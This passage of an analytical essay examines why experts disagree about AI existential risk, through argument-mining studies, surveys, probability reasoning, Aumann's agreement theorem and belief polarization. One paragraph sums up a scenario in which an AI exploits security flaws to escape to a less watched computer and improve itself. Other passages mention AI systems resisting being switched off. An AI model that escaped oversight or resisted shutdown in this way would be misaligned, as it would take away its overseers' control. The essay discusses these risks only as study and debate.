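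Factual claims made up 38.6 percent of the premises but only about half that share of the roots of disagreement. Forecasts' share of the roots was more than twice their share of the premises, and forecasts and causal claims together accounted for two-thirds of the roots. This fits the 2023 collaboration, whose participants also disagreed mainly about how AI would develop rather than about morality.

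### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, while Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99 percent. On the podcast, LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between their arguments and traced them to three underlying causes.

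- One is a forecast. LeCun expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat before anything smarter, and to add guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, rewrite their own code and come into contact with malicious people.
- Another is causal. LeCun thinks that many developers will have powerful AI, so the good systems can be used against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy replies that an existential mistake leaves no second chance.
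- The last is classed as factual. LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy doubts that this pattern applies to a disaster nobody can recover from.

The other four contradictions depend on the forecast. For example, LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer by improving them over decades. That comparison works only if engineers also have decades, or at least several attempts, to improve AI.

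The list makes the dispute much clearer, but there may not be exactly three roots. The causal and factual roots both set a claim of LeCun's against Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so they look like one disagreement counted twice. The two conclusions are also easier to reconcile than the models' output suggests. Airlines manage the risk of crashes without guaranteeing that none will ever happen. Part of the argument may therefore be about how safe AI needs to be, a question of values that isn't on the models' list for this pair.

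A comparison of the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky found a different source of disagreement. They disagree about whether a hypothetical scenario counts as evidence, as well as about the future. Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk contain no testable predictions and are self-contradictory, because they involve an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes to a less closely watched computer and improves itself there.

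Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments on each side. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten speakers on the optimistic side saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and five argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans, such as a desire to dominate. The researchers summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence, or whether AI is a product whose behaviour its makers can plan or something whose abilities and failures will surprise them.

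### How far to trust the comparison

One podcast host chose all the guests, and they may not have given their real reasons. Guests in 2018 and 2026 were also talking about very different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement may only reflect what happened in between.

The disagreements the models identified are also less certain than the arguments they extracted. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. They didn't check the contradictions, the choice of roots or the labels on them. DeepSeek and Claude both found a given contradiction about 74 percent of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type about 85 percent of the time. Some labels are debatable. For example, LeCun claims that certain AI systems can include a rule to obey humans. The models classed this as a present fact, but the two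 sides dispute whether such a rule would work in a superintelligence.

People leave many of their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could miss them. The models' analysis therefore included implied premises, which made up more than 40 percent of the evaluative premises recorded. But identifying an unstated value involves guesswork, and a guess that makes the speaker sound reasonable may hide a real conflict. The broad finding that forecasts and causal claims matter most is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

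### Would sceptics worry more if they knew more?

Some optimists may not have encountered the pessimists' arguments. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some support for this. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16 percent from people in industry and 9 percent from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

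The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. But the clusters weren't clearly separated. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

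Many respondents knew little about safety research. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The gap was larger on another question. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

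Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and worry can't show this, since people may worry first and read afterwards. Choice of career could also produce the link, because safety researchers know these terms from their jobs. The sample of 111 included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, but ten people with extreme answers can affect a correlation in a sample that size.

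Field's survey also included an experiment, which is a better way to identify causes. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people got far enough to be counted, about 22 per text, and each spent a few minutes reading. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, and it is weak evidence of what months of study would do.

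The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had done months of study, so unfamiliarity can't explain their view. Knowing an argument also doesn't oblige anyone to accept it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that the force of the instrumental convergence arguments is still under investigation. They point out that an AI might seek power, but not strongly enough to destroy humanity, just as countries seek power without wiping out every rival.

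### The trouble with long arguments

Some sceptics know the arguments well but distrust how they are built. The forecaster Nuño Sempere puts the chance of doom at about 10 percent, but thinks something has gone wrong when people say 80 percent or more. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere objects to long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. Many of the original arguments concerned machines quite unlike today's, and Sempere isn't sure which of the worries still apply.

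Sempere gives an example from economics, the argument that a tax on the value of land causes no waste because nobody can respond to it by making less land. Many people have found this convincing, but officials would have to measure the land's value separately from whatever the owner had done with it, and doing so may bring back some of the waste. Each step looked sound, but the argument needed a more solid concept of "land value" than it had.

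Sempere therefore separates the probability an argument implies from the probability a person should assign to the outcome. Suppose an argument implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, but you think there is only a 50 percent chance that its concepts fit the real world, and you would put the risk at 10 percent if they don't. Your overall estimate should be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

A commenter on the 2023 collaboration pointed out that predicting a break with precedent takes some theory, but needing theory doesn't make long arguments more reliable. A better defence of the pessimists' long arguments is that optimists use them too. On the podcast, LeCun's optimistic case had 15 premises and Yampolskiy's pessimistic one had eight. Across all the AI topics in the study by Koçak and colleagues, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47, and the two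 sides used a similar mix of premise types. Even the simple argument that no technology has wiped us out yet works only if AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter.

However, the number of premises doesn't show how fragile an argument is. If every premise has to be true, each extra one makes the conclusion less likely. But some of LeCun's premises are separate reasons for the same conclusion, so if one fails, the others can still support it.

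### How multiplying probabilities can mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which made Trump's overall chance 0.5⁶, or about 2 percent. Yudkowsky revisited this estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed four of the stages. With two stages left, Trump's chance was 25 percent by Silver's method but 74 percent on prediction markets.

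The correct way to multiply is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages without fully imagining that Trump had already won the earlier ones. Those wins would have shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to an outcome and like to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

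Several readers replied that the method is sound. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used it all the time. The readers are right that the equation is always true, and one surprising election doesn't show that people usually misuse it. But small changes in how someone uses it can change the answer enormously.

| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
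|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs six things to happen, each with a 50% chance | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% |
| The same, but each of the last five has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened | 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 16.4% |
| Survival needs six things to happen, each with a 50% chance | 1 − 0.5⁶ = 98.4% |
| There are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1% |
| There are ten routes, each with a 5% chance overall, but all need the same condition, which has a 10% chance | at most 10% |

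Someone who gives each of six steps a 50 percent chance will put the risk of catastrophe at 1.6 percent if catastrophe requires every step, or 98.4 percent if survival does. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics listed steps to extinction and the concerned group listed steps to survival. Neither argument means much until someone explains why the chances differ from 50 percent and how much success at one step raises the chance of success at the next.

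The last two rows show an error described in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. A pessimist who lists many routes to disaster can make disaster look likely even if each route is improbable. But if all the routes require an AI that wants to harm people and is able to, they are versions of the same risk.

Leaving something out can also make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a huge catastrophe, and such a catastrophe would have a 10 percent chance of leading to extinction or permanent collapse. The chance of either outcome by this route is 2 percent, but someone who forgets the second step will say 20 percent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humanity could also lose control gradually and permanently, with no single catastrophe. If that has a 3 percent chance, the total is 5 percent, and an estimate that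 includes only the sudden route is too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise adds up two routes to doom after an AI takeover, each through a separate failure of the AI's design.

### Which arguments survive

Even a careful person can only weigh the arguments they come across. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* presents Phil Trammell's account of how this can make a weak case look strong. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step case, and at each step 60 percent of those still listening accept it while the rest lose interest and leave. After five steps, only 78 people remain, all of them believers.

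Those 78 people will notice that everyone who has studied the whole case agrees with it. They'll also notice that most people who heard any particular step accepted it, so each doubter's objection will seem unusual and mistaken. Yet the full case has persuaded fewer than 8 percent of the people who started. People could drop out this way whether the conclusion was true or false, so agreement among those who stayed is weak evidence for it.

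Trammell predicts that most people chosen at random and made to hear everything would remain unpersuaded. The 2023 collaboration came fairly close to testing this, but its sceptics weren't a random sample, because the organisers had picked people who were still unpersuaded after the 2022 tournament.

Two readers of Trammell's argument raised good objections. One became more worried over four years, partly from reading the critics, who often seemed to miss the main points. The other noted that committed believers are usually hard to persuade, whereas if they had accepted each step only by chance, a single new counterargument should change many of their minds. Something besides chance must therefore be sustaining their belief.

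People who fear AI doom also put more effort into arguing their case than people who don't. The essay *motivation gaps*, by a critic of the case for doom, compares this to religion. Christians go from door to door because they think souls are at stake, but hardly any atheists do, because they don't think much depends on it. Someone who judged the question by how well the visitors argued would become a Christian. In the same way, people who fear extinction have a strong reason to spend years improving their arguments, while people who don't usually work on something else. The essay estimates that AI safety had received about half a billion dollars, and that almost no organisation existed to argue the other side.

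This should make people cautious about counting arguments or comparing how polished they are, but it isn't a reason to ignore the arguments. There are more good arguments for a round Earth than for a flat one because the Earth is round, and a reader can still check each argument for mistakes.

### Money, status and friends

*Motivation gaps* also predicted that AI companies would pay for scepticism if regulation began to threaten their profits, as oil companies had done with climate change. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, reported that supporters and opponents of AI were spending tens of millions of dollars on the American elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that by October the industry's political committees were changing tactics because voters in both parties disliked AI. This only partly supports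 the prediction, because the money went to elections rather than to research into whether doom is likely.

People on both sides have a financial interest in what they believe. Staff at AI companies would rather not think their work endangers everyone, and staff at safety organisations depend on donors who believe AI does. In the podcast study, people from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI in general. Self-interest could explain this, but so could optimists being more likely to join AI companies.

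Social pressure also pushes people both toward and away from worry about AI. Sempere suspects that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area become more worried partly because their new friends treat worry as the rational view. Qureshi, introducing an interview about the region's technology industry, calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Both could be right, since safety researchers and start-up founders in the same area may want to impress different people.

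Motivated reasoning, or reaching a conclusion because you want it to be true, is probably common in this dispute. But accusing people of it is a poor way to decide who is right, because anyone can accuse either side and the accusation doesn't identify a mistake. Considering motives is more useful when someone speaks against their own interest. A researcher at an AI company does this by warning that AI could kill everyone, unless the warning also makes the company's products sound impressive.

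### What would settle each kind of disagreement

Data can settle factual disagreements. LeCun said on the podcast that a language model doesn't meaningfully help someone design a biological weapon beyond what search engines and libraries offer. Researchers can test claims like this by giving people a harmless task that needs similar skills and comparing how well they do with and without a model.

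Forecasts become easier to judge as evidence comes in, but testing a causal claim takes an experiment. To test whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, researchers could have some models defend a computer network while others attack it. LeCun and Yampolskiy might still disagree about how to interpret the result, because researchers could restart the experiment if the defenders lost, whereas extinction would be permanent. The two would need to agree beforehand on which results would count as evidence about much more capable systems.

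If LeCun uses "manageable" to mean that the risk is small, and Yampolskiy uses "safe" to mean that it is zero forever, they could replace both words with a number, such as a one in a million chance of catastrophe each year, and argue about whether AI can meet it. Choosing the number is a matter of values. Some people would accept a higher risk in return for faster cures for disease and others would not, and no experiment can show which of them is right, so they would have to negotiate.

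Andreessen's complaint that the case for doom isn't scientific doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for belief. Part of this disagreement could still become a factual question. If sceptics think that long theoretical arguments about new technology usually fail, someone could collect many old ones and count how many made predictions that came true. Finding the failures would be the hard part, since people tend to forget predictions that came to nothing.

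## Should rational people end up agreeing?

The two groups in the 2023 collaboration remained far apart after months of argument, and nobody has shown that either was being unreasonable. Yet there is a mathematical argument that rational people shouldn't remain so divided. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start with the same prior and are fully aware of each other's credences can't go on disagreeing, even if they have seen quite different evidence. The proof is sound, so if people still disagree about AI, they must not meet at least one of its assumptions.

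### Aumann's theorem

The theorem is about ideal Bayesians, people who update their credences exactly as probability theory requires. If two such people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

Two people have the same prior if they would assign the same probabilities whenever they had the same information. A fact is common knowledge between Ann and Bob if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. If Ann and Bob watch something happen and can see each other watching, it becomes common knowledge. Their credences also become common knowledge if they tell each other what they are and trust each other.

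The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in an event A is *a* and that Bob's is *b*. Let C be the set of all the possible states of the world that their common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private evidence divides C into separate cases C₁, C₂ and so on, and her credence must be *a* in every one of them, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. So for each case

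P(A and Cᵢ) = a × P(Cᵢ).

Adding up the cases gives P(A and C) = *a* × P(C), so the probability of A across all of C is *a*. (If a coin has a 30 percent chance of landing heads on weekdays and a 30 percent chance at weekends, it has a 30 percent chance overall.) Bob's evidence divides C differently, but the same steps show that the probability of A across C is *b*. Since Ann and Bob share a prior, that probability has only one value, so *a* = *b*.

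### Agreeing by trading numbers

Ann and Bob may start with different credences, so they need some way to reach common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that taking turns announcing their credences is enough, provided that each can distinguish only a finite number of possibilities. Each treats the other's number as a clue to what the other has seen.

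In this example, the world is in one of four equally likely states, and a disaster happens in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. Ann can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob can tell only whether it is 4. The table shows what each would announce in each state.

| State | Disaster? | Ann, first | Bob, first | Ann, second | Bob, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (true)** | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
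| 2 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ann knows that the state is 1 or 2, so she says 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said 1/2 in any state. He knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and says 1/3. His answer rules out state 4, which Ann had already ruled out, so she repeats 1/2. If the state were 3, she would have known it as soon as Bob ruled out 4, and she would have said 0. Bob therefore rules out state 3 and changes his answer to 1/2.

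Ann and Bob have agreed without either of them giving a reason. Ann never changed her estimate, and Bob changed his only because he worked out what she must have seen to keep hers. Their agreement doesn't make them right, because the disaster is going to happen and they both give it a 50 percent chance.

Aumann used the same four states to show why the theorem needs common knowledge. Before anyone speaks, Ann can work out that Bob's credence is 1/3 and Bob can work out that hers is 1/2, yet they still disagree. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann wouldn't know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his credence, which means it isn't common knowledge.

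This process differs from haggling, in which each side gives ground until they meet in the middle. *Review: "We can't disagree forever"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90 percent towards heads or 90 percent towards tails. Somebody tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90 percent confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her confidence, Benjamin raises his to about 94 percent, because she may have seen the other toss. Averaging their numbers would have left them both at 90 percent.

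The same example shows what people lose by sharing only their probabilities. If Abigail and Benjamin had said which toss they saw, they would have ended at 90 percent if they saw the same toss, or about 99 percent if they saw different ones. Two forecasters who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent have even more to gain from sharing their evidence, since they may have read the same three essays or done separate research for ten years.

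Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the number two people agree on can differ from the one they would reach by pooling their information. But they also proved that a single step of the exchange nearly always gives the pooled answer. This second result depends on people stating exact numbers. In another of the LessWrong examples, a player with a slightly unfair die reveals the roll by announcing a credence between 16.4 and 17.0 percent. A player who rounded to the nearest whole percent would reveal much less, and people who argue about AI usually round to the nearest 5 or 10 percent.

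### How long should it take?

Ann and Bob needed only four announcements, but the 1982 paper also proved that a rational exchange can take any number of steps. Two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers at every step but the last, and then agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite list of announcements could come from two ideal Bayesians with a common prior. The only exceptions are lists in which an announcement of 0 or 1 is followed by a different number, because complete certainty amounts to having a proof. In one example, the pair agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a row and then jump to 3/4.

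A transcript of four months of deadlock therefore can't prove that the forecasters in it were irrational. But this is weak support for them, because the proof constructs a set of possible worlds to fit the transcript and gives no reason to think that real people's evidence has such an odd structure.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, asked how much talking rational people would need in order to agree approximately. *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proves that two people with a common prior will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have credences within ε of each other after at most

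1 ÷ (δ × ε²) messages.

The two people need at most 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages to have a 90 percent chance of agreeing to within 10 percentage points, however much they know.

The proof tracks the average square of their credences. This average tends to rise as people learn more, because their credences spread out towards 0 and 1. Aaronson showed that as long as the two have at least a δ chance of disagreeing by more than ε, every message raises the average by more than δ × ε². Since the average can never exceed 1, this can happen only a limited number of times.

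A thousand messages would be a long but feasible conversation, and the participants in the 2023 collaboration had eight weeks. But agreement to within 10 percentage points wouldn't settle much, because an optimist at 0.1 percent and a pessimist at 10 percent are already that close. The limit rises to a million messages for a 99 percent chance of getting within one point.

Aaronson's paper also includes a result that is easier to compare with real arguments. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it's 90 percent. If they share a prior, she should expect his next answer to be 90 percent on average. It might be 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't be able to predict whether it will be above or below 90. Most people in her position would hope to move him only to 10 or 15 percent.

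Disagreements about AI fail this test badly. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk from AI at 25 percent and tells this to an optimist who puts it at 0.1 percent. The pessimist can be almost certain that the optimist's next estimate will be below 25 percent. So even if both are reasonable, they are not ideal Bayesians with a common prior who trust each other.

### Are lasting disagreements dishonest?

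The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson draw a harsh conclusion from this. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), they imagine John and Mary each glimpsing a car as it speeds away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. If Mary believes that John is honest and would think as she does if he had seen what she saw, she has no good reason to favour her own impression just because it is hers. (The equal weight view, which the next section covers, starts from a similar thought.)

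Cowen and Hanson find that this conclusion survives when they weaken most of Aumann's assumptions. It holds even if John and Mary are slightly unsure that they heard each other correctly, or have biases that some part of their minds tries to correct. The common prior is the assumption that matters, so if John and Mary keep disagreeing, the most likely explanation is that they have different priors. Cowen and Hanson think the difference is usually that each person starts out believing that they reason better than other people. They cite a survey in which 94 percent of professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

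People readily criticise this kind of self-flattery in others. Cowen and Hanson therefore call most disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break the standards of reasoning they hold others to. They think most people deceive themselves about this, and they aren't accusing people of lying about their beliefs.

They support this with a rough calculation. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an honest truth-seeker who follows the theory, and that two such people would recognise each other in a long conversation and stop having dishonest disagreements. If two billion people each have 100 long conversations, there should be

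(1/10,000)² × 100 × 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000

pairs of people who no longer disagree in this way. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from pairs in which one is the other's devoted follower. They conclude that such truth-seekers must be extremely rare or unable to recognise each other, and that readers have little reason to think they are among them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from self-flattery to disagreement in general. Professors may overrate their teaching and still disagree about AI for some other reason. Cowen and Hanson accept that a disagreement can be honest if it comes from a difference in priors that favours neither person, and the AI dispute may partly come from such a difference. Expecting the world to change slowly isn't self-flattery. Cowen and Hanson also observe that academics who accept the theory go on disagreeing, and infer that these academics care about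 other things more than truth. But some of them may think that rational people can have different priors.

Their argument is still useful to both sides. A pessimist who dismisses the superforecasters as too conventional, or an optimist who dismisses safety researchers as caught up in a story, could ask whether they have evidence that their own judgment on such matters is better or have only assumed it.

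### Must rational people share a prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that differences in rational belief come only from differences in information, so people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for disagreeing. Aumann noted that people who respect each other still disagree strongly. This could count against Harsanyi's view, but Aumann thought the explanation might instead be that they suspect each other of systematic errors.

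Another argument for common priors is based on where priors come from. If Ann's and Bob's priors differ, something caused the difference, such as their genes, friends or teachers. If those causes had been swapped, Ann would have Bob's prior and be just as confident in it. Hanson argues that if Ann thinks the swap was as likely as what actually happened, and that the causes had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, she has no good reason to prefer her own prior.

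Aaronson expected to find that agreement takes too much talking or computing. After proving that the talking was manageable, he attributed disagreement to people having different priors instead. He argues that nothing in physics, biology or mathematics picks out one prior for everybody, and that people's priors are part of who they are. Ann can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior, but she can't make herself believe it. Aaronson still thinks some priors are better than others, because otherwise the word "rational" would mean nothing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, also call the assumption of identical priors problematic for applying Aumann's theorem in practice.

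Hanson's argument gives people a reason to be less confident in a prior they acquired by accident. But it doesn't establish what they should believe instead, which is a serious gap when the subject is AI. Both sides know that no earlier technology wiped out humanity, and that the arrival of humans went badly for many other animals. They disagree about which comparison is closer, and there are too few cases like AI for anyone to check.

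People with different priors can still disagree after they learn the same things and agree about what those things mean. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a pessimist puts it at 25 percent. They then see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
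|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| After evidence that multiplies the odds by 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| After evidence that multiplies the odds by 10,000 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

Both respond correctly to the evidence in the second row, yet the gap between them triples. Enough evidence would bring them together, but a factor of 10,000 would be hard to get from anything short of the catastrophe itself.

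### Trust, definitions and thinking time

Aumann's theorem assumes that people trust each other, and optimists and pessimists don't always. If an optimist thinks a safety researcher is exaggerating to attract donations, the researcher's stated estimate is poor evidence of what the researcher knows. But a little suspicion can explain only a little disagreement. Suppose an optimist who puts the risk at 2 percent would move to 20 percent if the researcher were certainly sincere, and stay at 2 percent if not. With a 10 percent chance of insincerity, the optimist should move to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. Moving only to 3 percent would make sense only if the optimist thought the researcher was about 94 percent likely to be insincere. Few people on either side would say that about most of their opponents.

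People may also mean different things by "doom". In theory this wouldn't stop people with a common prior from agreeing, since, as Aaronson points out, they would give the same probability to each reading of an ambiguous sentence. In practice it's easier to agree on a definition, though the two groups in the 2023 collaboration did so and still disagreed widely.

Limited thinking power is a much bigger obstacle. Aaronson devised a way for people with limited powers to imitate an ideal Bayesian conversation, but even a 50 percent chance of agreeing to within 50 percentage points could take more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. He thinks better methods would need far fewer. The LessWrong review describes a person trying the same thing, who hears that someone's credence is now 70 percent, tries to infer what they must have seen, and gets stuck. It recommends that people share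 their observations and analysis as well as their numbers.

Unlike people, ideal Bayesians also see every consequence of what they already know, so they learn nothing from an argument that contains no new facts. Much of the case for and against AI doom consists of such arguments. When a pessimist explains why an AI with almost any goal might resist being switched off, the optimist mainly learns a line of reasoning.

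Cowen and Hanson don't think this excuses lasting disagreement. Someone who has followed one train of thought should be glad to hear where another person's led, much as they would want a second measurement. They cite a proof by Hanson about people who want to believe what an ideal Bayesian would but can't calculate everything. If two such people make a few simple calculations and still agree to disagree about a matter of fact, they must also be willing to disagree about something that, like the answer to a sum, private information can't affect. Their disagreement is then about who reasons better, and neither can defend it by citing private information.

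### Moving apart on the same evidence

In the table of priors above, the optimist and the pessimist both became more worried. The same evidence can also make one rational person more worried and another less. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he becomes less confident.

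In another of their examples, two doctors disagree about whether a patient has disease 1 or disease 2. A test then finds high cholesterol, which is likely if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. To put numbers on it, suppose the test finds high cholesterol 90 percent of the time in those two cases and 10 percent otherwise. Dr A puts the chance that the patient's blood sugar is low at 80 percent, and Dr B puts it at 20 percent.

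For Dr A, the probability of this result is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% under disease 1 and 26% under disease 2. For Dr B, these figures are reversed. If Dr A began at 60% for disease 1 and Dr B at 40%, the result should move Dr A up to 81% and Dr B down to 19%. Both have followed the rules of probability, and the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 62.

This can't happen if the disease is the only thing that affects the test and the doctors agree about how it does so. They move apart only if they disagree about something else that affects the result, in this case the patient's blood sugar. They could therefore stop moving apart by measuring it, just as Alice and Bob could ask who is playing white.

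In a real example from the 2023 collaboration, Ume and other concerned participants expected to react in opposite directions to the same finding by METR. For them, the equivalent of blood sugar is whether a dangerous AI would show what it can do in a test, which is much harder to measure.

### Can people rationally drift apart when they see it coming?

The doctors couldn't have predicted which way the test would move them. If high cholesterol would have raised Dr A's credence in disease 1, normal cholesterol would have lowered it, and the two possibilities balanced out in advance. Real people, though, can often predict how their opinions will change. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst describes going to a liberal university while an old friend took a job in a conservative town. Both could have guessed how their politics would change. Under standard Bayesian theory, a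 rational person can't make this kind of prediction, because anyone who expects to become more confident of something should already be more confident of it.

Dorst argues that such a drift can still be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning it's hard to know how to respond to it. The central example is a word puzzle where you decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you know the answer is yes. If you don't, there may be no word or you may have missed it, and it isn't clear how much your confidence should fall.

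Suppose half of these strings can be completed, and you find the word in half of those, or 25 percent of all the strings. If you knew these figures, after each failure you should lower your confidence that the string can be completed to 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33 percent. Your average confidence would then be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%, the same as before you searched. But if you don't know how good you are at the puzzle, Dorst thinks it is reasonable to stay close to 50 percent after a failure. If you lower your confidence only to 45 percent, your average rises to 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45%, or about 59 percent. After enough puzzles, you'll be confident that more than half the strings can be completed, even though each search was a sensible way to find out about one string.

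Searching for flaws in an argument is a similar task. A pessimist who finds a mistake in a reassuring article about AI has learned something definite, but one who finds none may wonder whether they missed one. Someone who spends more time looking for mistakes in reassuring articles than in alarming ones will tend to become more worried, and an optimist with the opposite habit less worried. Dorst thinks this can explain some of what psychologists call confirmation bias, since people's existing beliefs make flaws in opposing arguments easier to recognise.

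One natural objection is that anyone who can see the drift coming should correct for it. Someone who has done hundreds of word puzzles can look up the answers, learn how often they miss a word, and lower their confidence by the right amount each time they fail to find one. Dorst's explanation therefore works best where people get little feedback. It fits forecasts of AI catastrophe better than word puzzles because nobody can look up which arguments about 2100 were sound.

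There is also some evidence that bias contributes to polarisation. *Contested science*, a study of views on climate change and nanotechnology, found that people with better insight into how they interpreted evidence were less likely to polarise. *Knowledge through social networks*, a review, notes that groups polarise more when something draws attention to their members' group identity, even though this shouldn't affect how hard it is to find a flaw in an argument. Neither result rules out Dorst's mechanism, but both suggest that it explains only part of polarisation.

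People who can't correct their own one-sided searches can still get help from someone whose searches favor the other side. An optimist will readily point out flaws that a pessimist missed in an alarming article. The participants in the 2023 collaboration did this for each other for eight weeks, and their views ended up only slightly closer, so one-sided searching is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

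## Where does a 50 percent chance of being wrong come from?

If two equally reliable people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so each has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. This argument is much simpler than Aumann's theorem, which is about ideal reasoners with a common prior, and few people would claim to be one. It is harder to say whether you may move away from 50 percent because, on reflection, you find your own reasoning better.

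### The arithmetic

Suppose Nina and Omar each answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. Nina is right and Omar wrong with probability *r*(1 − *r*), and Omar is right and Nina wrong with the same probability. So when they disagree, the chance that Nina is right is

r(1 − r) ÷ [2r(1 − r)] = 1/2.

*r* cancels out, so the answer is the same for two experts as for two people who do little better than guessing. Their reliability affects how often they disagree and how much to trust them when they agree.

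| Each is right | They disagree | Nina is right, if they disagree | Both are right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 48% of the time | 50% | 69% |
| 80% of the time | 32% of the time | 50% | 94% |
| 95% of the time | 9.5% of the time | 50% | 99.7% |

Someone can be right 95 percent of the time and still have a 50 percent chance of being wrong in a disagreement, though they may find this hard to accept. Two such people rarely disagree, and they do so only when one of them has made a mistake.

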